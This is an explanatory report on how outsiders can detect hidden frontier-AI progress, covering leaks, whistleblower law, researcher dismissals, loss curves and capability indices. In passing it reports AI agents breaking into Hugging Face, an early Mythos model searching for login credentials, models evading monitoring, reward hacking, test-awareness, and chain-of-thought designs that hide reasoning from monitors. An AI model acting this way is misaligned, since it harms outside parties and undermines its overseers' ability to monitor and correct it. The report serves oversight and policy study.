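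A drop in publications has revealed a secret project before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that their work had become secret. But AI companies also have a commercial reason to publish less, since rivals read their papers. Even when OpenAI announced GPT-4 in 2023, it left the model's size and training data out of the technical report. Papers also take months to appear, so outsiders could tell a real decline from an ordinary lull only if it lasted a long time.

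Companies sometimes test new models on public sites where visitors compare anonymous chatbots. In May 2024, one called "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot" appeared on Chatbot Arena, and about a week later OpenAI confirmed that it was a version of GPT-4o. Outsiders can try these models themselves, which gives them more direct evidence of progress than a building or a contract does. But companies usually run these tests shortly before release, so outsiders get little advance notice. An unfamiliar name may also belong to a minor variant or to a different company's model than outsiders assume.

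Sudden price cuts are weaker evidence. A stronger internal model could help a developer build a cheaper public one, but so could better chips, and competition can force a cut without any technical advance. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Anthropic cancelled a price rise planned for 1 September 2026, which would have taken Claude Sonnet 5's input price from $2 to $3 per million tokens (the word fragments a model reads). The size of that concession is unclear because newer Claude models divide the same text into about 30% more tokens, so text that used to count as a million tokens now costs $2.60.

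### How much one signal should change an estimate

An outsider can use Bayes' rule to update their estimate of whether a developer has a hidden advance. Here, a hidden advance means an internal model at least a year of normal progress ahead of the best public one, since almost every developer has some unreleased model. As an illustration, an outsider who gives this a 20% chance sees the developer begin an unusually large data centre. If they judge that three times as likely with the advance as without it, their estimate should rise to about 43%.

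A 20% chance of a hidden advance means odds of 1 to 4. A developer with an advance is three times as likely to start a large data centre, so seeing construction raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. Among 100 hypothetical developers, 20 have an advance, and 12 of those (60%) start a large data centre. Of the 80 without an advance, 16 (20%) do the same. An outsider who sees construction is therefore looking at one of 28 developers, 12 of which have an advance. An innocent explanation is still more likely.

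Now the outsider also hears about a big chip order and a new power contract. A company that builds a data centre will buy chips and electricity for it, whatever it plans to do there. Once the outsider knows about the building, the other two reports are therefore nearly as likely with or without a hidden advance. If each is only 1.2 times as likely given an advance, the probability of one rises to about 52%. If all three reports were independent and each three times as likely given an advance, the odds would be 27 to 4, a probability of 87%. An employee's account would be stronger evidence than the chip order or the power contract, unless the employee was also guessing from the construction.

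The factor of three is usually a matter of judgement, but Ho and colleagues ran simulations that let us calculate a similar figure. They simulated a doubling in the speed of AI progress and checked whether their scale of capability would reveal it. With moderate noise, their method raised an alarm within two or three months. It also raised an alarm in an average of 38% of simulations where nothing had changed. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would be only about 2.6 times as likely with an acceleration as without one. That would raise a 20% estimate of the chance of an acceleration to about 40%. The method also relies on models with test scores, so a company could speed up internally without setting it off.

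Past disclosures provide a rough check on this worry. Ho and colleagues found that extending the public trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's models, probably because of the rise of reasoning models. By September 2024, OpenAI had already had an early form of o1 for about ten months, but the public trend did not reflect it. Epoch has compared its power estimates with known values, but there is no obvious way to do the same for guesses about hidden capability, so outsiders cannot say how often such guesses are right.

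### Could an AI-driven acceleration stay secret?

The most serious thing a developer could hide is an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress in which AI systems design their own successors. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research describes how one might start. Perhaps only a few dozen top human researchers drive the biggest advances today, he says, while a company whose AI matched them could run thousands or millions of copies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in *When AI Builds AI* that such an explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

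*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* is more confident that a company could carry one out. It guesses that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after it first exists, and expects them to lengthen this delay as the stakes rise. The delays that outsiders can date in 2026 are shorter, but they are minimums.

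Both essays assume that companies will want secrecy, perhaps because they fear public panic, a government shutdown, or rivals speeding up at the news. Companies' behaviour so far mostly suggests otherwise. OpenAI has advertised the mathematical results of its unreleased models, and frontier companies have been hiring salespeople. That could change once a model is more useful to its developer for research than as a product. AI Futures Project doubts that secrecy would slow rivals, because it thinks they are already racing about as hard as they can. It expects China's government to find out anyway, much as the Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project while Congress did not. If so, secrecy would mainly keep information from the public and legislators.

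Keeping a secret also requires that few people know it. The forum essay argues that AI workers make this easier, because a company can monitor everything they do, erase their memories and prevent them from leaving. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, where an outside company could notice them. This weakens the claim that a company can prevent agents from leaving, and it shows that they can accidentally expose a project. The human workforce is also not shrinking yet, and more than two dozen people talked to Mills about unreleased models.

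Money looks like less of an obstacle to secret AI development than it did in 2025. The forum essay's main cost estimate is $10 billion to $100 billion, and it raises the question of whether private investors would pay that much for something the public couldn't see. OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 alone falls in the middle of that range. A developer of that size could pay for the work out of its ordinary budget and keep selling weaker models. However, OpenAI had an operating loss of almost $21 billion in 2025, so it depends on investors. They may insist on seeing what they are paying for, and each one who does could leak it.

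The AI Futures Project concedes that secrecy would fail if training required something conspicuous, such as learning from millions of customer conversations. OpenAI says its unreleased mathematics model surpassed Astra before any customer had used it, though data from customers of older models may have helped.

In the comments under the forum essay, one reader doubts that progress would jump suddenly. The author replies that progress could be smooth inside the company and still look sudden outside. If a developer keeps releasing models at the same intervals while its research speeds up, each release will be a bigger improvement than the last. Outsiders could measure these improvements only after each release, and couldn't measure them at all if the company stopped releasing its best models.

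The data centres themselves would probably not reveal the secret. Outsiders might calculate that a company had far more chips than its customers could need, but they would need to know how many people use each model and how much computing power each answer takes. The company could make the estimate harder by serving small, efficient models and using the spare chips for research. Most of the construction would also be finished before the explosion began. If the explosion lasted only a few months, outsiders might see one set of quarterly chip figures during it, and the annual accounts would arrive after it ended.

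## Learning from leaks, employees and whistleblowers

Employees can describe what an unreleased model does, which nobody can work out from satellite images or chip orders. But they risk their jobs by talking, and outsiders usually can't check what they say. Some of the most reliable information has come from accidental disclosures.

### The Claude Mythos leak

Anthropic kept the files for its website, from logos to draft articles, in one central store. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, explains that every file was public unless someone marked it private. The store had no login, so anyone with the technical knowledge could request unpublished files.

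Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, found the material separately. Pauwels, who reviewed it at Fortune's request, counted nearly 3,000 unpublished files. Many were unused banners and images, but one was a draft post announcing a new model. Fortune told Anthropic on 26 March 2026, and Anthropic closed off the files. The magazine published the story late that evening (27 March in Europe).

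Nolan's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (2026) describes the draft. Anthropic named the model Claude Mythos, wrote that its training was complete, and placed it in a new tier called Capybara, larger and more expensive than the Opus models. It considered the model "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and planned to offer it first to organisations that defend software against attack.

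Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing a general-purpose model with a small group of customers, and that the model had made meaningful advances in reasoning, coding and cybersecurity and was the most capable it had built. A spokesperson blamed "human error" for the exposure and called the files early drafts.

Outsiders still had no test scores. Until Anthropic published the system card on 7 April, they did not know that staff had been using Mythos since 24 February or that early versions had searched for login credentials. The leak gave the public 12 days' notice that the model existed but revealed very little about how it behaved. The draft was accurate about the release plan, since Anthropic did offer Mythos to defenders first.

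### Unnamed sources and public resignations

Unnamed sources can reveal a project much earlier. *OpenAI researchers spoke of risky discovery before CEO ouster* (The Japan Times, November 2023) cited two people who said that OpenAI researchers had sent the board a letter warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The reporters never saw the letter, and its writers did not respond to them. One source said that OpenAI had acknowledged a project called Q* in a message to staff. A company spokesperson said that the message had only alerted staff to media stories, without commenting on their accuracy.

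Q* was a real project that became o1. The alarm about it is harder to assess. People have used o1 without catastrophe, but researchers can reasonably fear where a discovery will lead even if the first product is harmless.

People who resign in public put their names to what they say, so outsiders can at least ask what they worked on. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a widely shared warning that some AI researchers thought their products might wipe out humanity. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shaken him days earlier, so he was reacting at least partly to a public document about a rival's models. His resignation is good evidence of how seriously he took the report, but it does little to show that Anthropic was hiding something.

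Later that month David Robinson left OpenAI's Safety Systems team. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that he wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous. Outsiders can learn from this judgement about how managers behave, even though it contains no information about a particular model.

A run of departures is ambiguous evidence of progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that he suspected colleagues were leaving because OpenAI was "fairly close" to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work) and was not ready for it. OpenAI did have an early form of o1 in-house at the time. But Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone who left, and he also complained that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what researchers could publish, which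 might lead people to resign even if progress had stalled.

The table compares these routes with a formal report to the authorities under a whistleblower law.

| Route | When the public hears | What outsiders can check | Cost to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental exposure | 12 days before the announcement, for Mythos | The company's own documents | None, since nobody chose to talk |
| Unnamed source | Ten months before release, for Q* | Little until a product appears | Dismissal, if the company identifies them |
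| Public resignation | Around the time the person leaves | Their name and role, seldom their evidence | Salary, and sometimes equity |
| Protected report | Perhaps never | Nothing directly, though officials may investigate | Possible retaliation, with a right to sue |

### Why employees keep quiet

An employee who signs a confidentiality agreement promises not to reveal company information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even if it reveals no secrets. Companies can make equity conditional on either promise, and equity (shares or rights to shares) makes up much of a researcher's pay.

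Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount that when Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he put nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because these laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared came from conduct that was not yet illegal.

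Companies also limit what each employee knows. Only a small group could use the first version of Mythos during its 24-hour review, and The Wall Street Journal describes the internal designs of OpenAI's models as among the company's most closely guarded secrets. Employees outside such a group have nothing to report, and those inside it know that the company will have few people to suspect if the information leaks.

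The legal gap the letter described is still mostly open. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" but protects only government employees. Federal law generally protects private-sector workers only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face attack and warned a government body could not have been sure of protection. Most states, though not New York, protect only reports of illegality.

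Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Colleagues cannot tell who is right, and some may keep their own objections to themselves.

### What California's SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects some warnings about lawful conduct. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It mainly protects a "covered employee", whom the California Legislature defines as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from stolen model weights, injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to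 escape monitoring.

A covered employee may report a developer if they have reasonable cause to believe either that it has broken SB 53's own rules, such as the duty to report serious incidents, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk". The danger need not involve an illegal act, but the definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

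The employee may take the report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees, who need only believe in good faith what they report. Each month the company must update the employee who made a report on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If an employee accuses a director of wrongdoing, that director does not receive the material. Directors therefore have a legal right to hear some concerns even if managers would prefer to keep them quiet.

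The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that employees need only good faith to use the anonymous reporting channel, but need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who sincerely reports a hunch could be identified and then fired, with no claim under this part of the law.

Employees who do qualify have a fairly strong position in court. They must show that their report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed them anyway. The fine is only $10,000 per violation, so the threat of a lawsuit probably deters a large developer more than the fine does.

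Other staff can report violations of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law, but that law does not protect them for reporting dangers that break no law. Contractors have neither protection, although developers often hire them to test models. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before passing it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

SB 53's bigger limitation for detecting hidden progress is that it doesn't cover progress itself. An employee who knows that the company has a model a year ahead of its public one has nothing to report under the law unless that model is catastrophically dangerous or the company has broken the law's rules, for example by misleading the public about catastrophic risk. The public also wouldn't hear about a successful report directly, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law and the Attorney General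 will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

### Proposals in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees nationwide who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to meet a threshold of 50 casualties. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) adds that the bill would cover former employees and independent contractors. Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. In late September he tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that one senator can block. The original bill was still pending on 5 November.

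The Great American AI Act, a draft package from the House of Representatives, has its own whistleblower protections. Its sponsors split it into separate bills, and none had reached the House floor as of September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The package could override state laws on frontier safety, including California's, and employees would then depend on whatever protections survived in the federal text.

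Each of these bills will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the form of their AI legislation as unclear.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. They were Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research's investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

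The Wall Street Journal traces the dismissals to a 1 September story in the news site The Information. The story claimed that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made the model more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, which researchers read to catch misbehaviour. Balesni had been campaigning inside OpenAI against designs that would hide those steps.

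OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood. A week later the company dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies more than once. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company's research leaders referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" and denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. The company told the Journal that it had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that the use of Signal was not the only reason for the firings.

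Balesni and Korbak believe they were fired for their contact with outside evaluators. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove the access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders or being The Information's source, and Greenblatt denies leaking to the site.

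These accounts conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI could have dismissed Balesni and Korbak largely over their contact with Greenblatt, and that contact could have broken its rules even if no secret passed between them. The dispute is over whether a secret did pass, and OpenAI has not published evidence that would settle it. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi finds that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's record. In 2024 the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, and he says the allegation was a pretext for punishing him after he took security concerns to the board. Zvi also acknowledges that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons not to explain itself.

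SB 53 might help the researchers less than expected. They are plausibly covered employees because they work on safety. Balesni says he discussed his concerns about opaque designs with a board member, which could count as a protected report if he reasonably believed there was a catastrophic risk. His conversations with Greenblatt would not count as protected reports.

The dismissals have made this kind of contact riskier, whatever the reason for them. In October, CNBC (2026) quoted a public post in which Balesni said former colleagues feared OpenAI would search their phones. The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, and in November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, but all three researchers criticised the terms.

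### Weighing an insider's claim

A reader can do most of the work with a few questions.

1. What exactly is the claim? "They have a new model" needs much less evidence than "it can do the work of a research team".
2. How does the person know? Someone who ran the tests is a better source than someone on another floor who heard about them.
3. How many separate origins does the story have? Suppose a hidden advance seems 20% likely, and an engineer with access is four times as likely to report one if it exists. One such report raises the estimate to 50%, and a second, independent one to 80%. If the second engineer merely heard it from the first, the estimate stays at 50%.
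4. What did speaking cost, and what does the speaker want? Kokotajlo's willingness to lose nearly $2 million is strong evidence that he was sincere. It doesn't make his forecasts right.
5. What did the company actually deny?
6. Which later disclosure would settle the matter?

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called The Information's story about Astra "confused", which is not a denial of any particular fact. He said he too worried about a race towards models that nobody can monitor. The dismissed researchers say they had raised concerns internally about designs that could speed up progress while making models harder to understand. People at OpenAI were therefore likely at least considering such designs. It is much less certain whether Astra uses one, and how much more capable that would make it.

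The strength of even the first conclusion depends on the leak dispute. If the researchers are telling the truth, their worries and The Information's story are two separate sources that agree. If one of them was behind the story, an outsider who counts both is counting the same person twice.

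## Checking the progress measures that developers publish

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing numbers for models that nobody outside the companies could use. Outsiders can check a number more easily than an insider's account, because they can compare it with earlier values and later releases. But the developer picks the measure, runs the test and decides when to report the result.

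### How log-perplexity works

At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss or simply loss, is the model's average error on text it has not seen:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

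Suppose the text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25. The natural logarithms are −0.22, −0.69 and −1.39. The log-perplexity is the negative of their average, which is 2.30 divided by 3, or about 0.77. Perplexity is e^0.77, about 2.2, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of zero.

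Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's results on 22 November 2026. The test text is a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI kept out of its models' training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI puts GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year, and Pachocki says the groundbreaking results began with a model at about 0.76.

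The chart also includes a model that OpenAI has not released. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives its value as 0.732, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The differences look small because the scale is logarithmic and the values are averaged over every token, including the easy ones. The geometric average of the probability given to the correct token was about 37% for GPT-3.5, about 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and about 48% for the unreleased model.

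### Turning the difference into months

The unreleased model's loss is 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2's. To convert that gap into time, an outsider needs to know how fast loss has been falling. The reported value for February 2026 is 0.871, which is less well documented than the other two values but plausible, since Zvi reads GPT-4.5 (0.876) and GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, as scoring about the same. Loss fell by 0.110 in the roughly nine months between that February value and GPT-6.2 in November. At that rate, the 0.029 gap equals roughly two and a half months of progress.

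The answer depends on the starting point. Microsoft says its own model, at 0.819, is close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI documented in July.

| Period | Fall in loss | Months | Value of the remaining 0.029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 to GPT-6.2 | 0.110 | 9 | 2.4 months |
| GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 (approximate) | 0.058 | 4.3 | 2.1 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 0.034 | 23 | 20 months |

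The recent pace makes more sense for a model built in November 2026, but the last row shows how much the estimate depends on that choice. The date of GPT-6.2 is also uncertain, because OpenAI must have had the base model before it sold the product. If that base model was already solving mathematics problems at the start of September, the 0.110 fall took about seven months, and at that rate the remaining 0.029 corresponds to a little under two months.

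Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what those capabilities will be. At the nine-month pace, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in February 2027 and 0.68 by early April. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation. He says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

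An outside forecast partly supports that explanation. In October 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* argued that a shortage of chips and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve models had only paused the growth of pretraining. Epoch researchers told Transformer they expected GPT-6 to resume the trend. They should therefore have expected a flat curve followed by a sharp fall.

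### Gains that loss does not register

OpenAI measures loss before most post-training. Reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable and leave its loss where it was. Anthropic's chief science officer pressed this point on 4 December in Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which also contains Anthropic's own loss curve. His strongest evidence comes from OpenAI's chart. He set its values beside scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

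| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

An outsider who had only OpenAI's loss figures in 2024 would have missed o1, the most important hidden advance of the period, because it didn't change the loss curve. Zvi notes that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. Kaplan, quoted by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, concludes that loss tends to put a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A very low loss is therefore good evidence that a developer has a strong model, but a flat curve is poor evidence that it lacks one.

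The relationship between the two measures also changes over time. 机器之心 reports that METR found OpenAI's loss has been falling 4 to 10 times as fast since early 2026, without a comparable acceleration in the capabilities index. So the 0.029 might represent two and a half months of pretraining progress but a different amount of progress in what customers can do with the model.

Only OpenAI and the partners it gives access to can inspect the test set. Code is also a narrow sample of the text models are trained on. Pachocki admits that it is a poor proxy for the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Zvi doubts this, but says OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out dataset is small.

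Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, cause a subtler problem. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens, and a model predicts them with an average loss of 0.80, for a total loss of 200. A second tokenizer cuts the same file into 200 longer tokens. A model that predicts the file equally well still has a total loss of 200, but its average is now 1.00, so it looks a quarter worse. If OpenAI did not correct for its change of tokenizer, the change may account for some of the flat stretch after GPT-4. This error would not affect the fall in 2026 as long as the newer models share a tokenizer.

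Finally, no model can reach zero error, because programmers make choices that nobody could predict, and Pachocki says the lowest achievable error, or floor, is unknown. If it is 0.60, then going from 0.761 to 0.732 removed 18% of the avoidable error. If it is 0.70, the same step removed almost half. Progress on the chart will slow as models approach the floor, and an outsider could mistake that for a real slowdown.

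### Comparing two laboratories

Microsoft followed OpenAI within days, when Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set for MAI-2 Base, a pretrained model. In a statement that Zvi reproduces, Suleyman says the two companies' numbers are directly comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer and OpenAI let it use the data. At the 2026 pace, Microsoft's base model would be about seven months behind OpenAI's unreleased one.

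Suleyman describes that access as a special case. For other laboratories he suggests bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, so the tokenizer no longer matters. Both models in the example above score 0.29 bits per byte. The comparison would still need a common text. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* summarises him as saying that laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. That is true in general, but the summary omits the one comparison he had just made.

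Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude to 0.225 for its latest internal model. These figures can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.732 because Anthropic uses its own data and units, but the shapes of the two curves can be. Both have fallen faster recently. Anthropic's loss fell about 1.7 times as fast in the 21 months after February 2025 as in the 23 months before, a much milder change than METR found at OpenAI. Because the curves come from separate data, their agreement in direction makes it somewhat less likely that OpenAI's curve is purely an artifact.

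### Anthropic's three unreleased models

Kaplan's charts include three internal models, which makes them a rare direct view of a release gap. 机器之心 gives these values:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Internal model | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | November | 0.237 | 179.4 |
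| Internal model | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

By its own measure, Anthropic had a better model in September than the one it released in November. The November internal model, which Kaplan identifies as the most capable that staff are using, is 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2. Released models gained 9.5 points in the five months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, and at that pace the lead equals about three and a half months of progress. Internal models gained 10.5 points in three months, and at that pace the lead is only two months. Measured by loss, the lead is about four and a half months at the pace of the two Fable releases.

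The August model illustrates Kaplan's argument on a small scale. It had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 and a lower score.

On the same day, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in training, and often far less. Outsiders had generally guessed higher. Kaplan says that as methods have improved, total training compute has become a worse guide to a model than its loss. Anyone who inferred Anthropic's capabilities from the size of its training runs would have overestimated its compute and underestimated its capabilities.

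### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", that none of them would cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI published the chart more for this purpose than to inform outsiders. His example of a sufficient milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. He thinks AI could start discovering many improvements to pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, and he doubts that safety research would keep up. A limit on loss would apply however much of the research AI had done. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and it can track improvement for longer than ordinary tests can. PYMNTS notes that he did not set a first limit or a date.

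Kaplan supports sharing loss data but objects to using it as the limit. A cap on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. This is a decisive objection to a limit based only on loss, though Pachocki did not quite propose one.

Kaplan also warns that developers could make loss look worse with almost no sacrifice. They could change the final stage of pretraining, add other training objectives, or let the format of the test data diverge from what the model has learned. Customers would not notice, because they don't choose models by their loss. But a company would have to weaken its product or lie to look worse on a capabilities index, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie.

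His third objection is that a cap on pretraining could make models less safe. Companies would probably apply more reinforcement learning to smaller models, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic's automated audits gave its smallest recent model, Haiku 5.5, a misalignment score of 3.19 and its largest, Fable 5.2, a 2.67 (lower is better). The evidence is weak, as Kaplan concedes, because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it might be taking a test. Stronger base models can also do more reasoning without writing it down, which is the danger Pachocki most wants to avoid.

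Instead, Kaplan would combine a capabilities index, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The third would be the most useful for detecting hidden progress, and Anthropic already publishes a version of it.

### The R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads. The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic discloses that it used its own models to make the ratings.

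Claude may overstate how much of the work it led, but the February figure limits how large a constant bias could be. If the rater had wrongly credited Claude with 5% of the work that people led, the February figure would have been about 5% or more. A constant error also can't produce a rise to 26%. An error that changed over time could produce one, if a newer model rated the later work more generously or if staff began to let Claude write the records that the rater used to judge who had led. Anthropic could test this by having the same model rate both months again and asking people outside the team to rate a random sample.

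Even if the 26% is accurate, it does not mean that research has become 26% faster. If the index counts human working time, Claude finishes its share instantly, and everything else takes as long as before, a 100-day project would take 74 days, a speed-up of 1.35 times. The true figure could be lower, since Claude may lead work that nobody would otherwise have done, or higher, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead. The index is better evidence of a change in how Anthropic works than of its rate of progress, for which Kaplan's dated AECI scores are more useful.

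### System cards and risk reports

System cards contain more detail than any single index, but they mostly describe models that are about to go on sale. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, covers the models Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI treated all three as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and found that none reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement. That last finding applied only to these three models, though an outsider might have taken it to mean that OpenAI had no model able to speed up its research significantly. Within a month, the company was presenting mathematical results from an internal version of Astra.

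A result missing from a card is weak evidence too, because companies differ in what they include. The review *GPT-5.6 The System Card* says that OpenAI's cards lack much of what Anthropic's contain. The reviewer could still use the card to place Sol well ahead of GPT-5.5 and short of Mythos, a judgement about products that outsiders could later test.

Risk reports can reveal more, since a developer may write one without launching anything. The important details are the date the developer stopped collecting evidence and the list of models it considered. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos while the company's latest risk report covered models only up to Opus 4.6. A reader should also check whether the conclusion covers models still in training, and whether the developer promises an update when staff start using a stronger model. Without that promise, a reassuring report can be out of date the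 day after publication.

### Checks an outsider can make

A common test set would help most with loss. A public one would soon end up in training data, so an independent body would have to keep the text private and report results in bits per byte. Preferably, the text would be written after the models had finished pretraining. Microsoft's result shows how its own model scores on OpenAI's test, but nobody independent has rerun OpenAI's models. Customers can't check the published loss because it describes the base model, and companies sell models after post-training. An evaluator working inside the company could rerun both the loss test and the automation ratings.

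Outsiders can also check the figures without permission, though more slowly, by waiting for later releases. When Anthropic releases its November model, Epoch can score it, and its lead over Fable 5.2 should be roughly 7 points. The two indices are not identical, so the lead is a better guide than the score itself. A lead of about that size would be good evidence that the December figures were honest. A different lead would be harder to interpret, since Anthropic might have trained the model further or added safeguards that reduce its scores.

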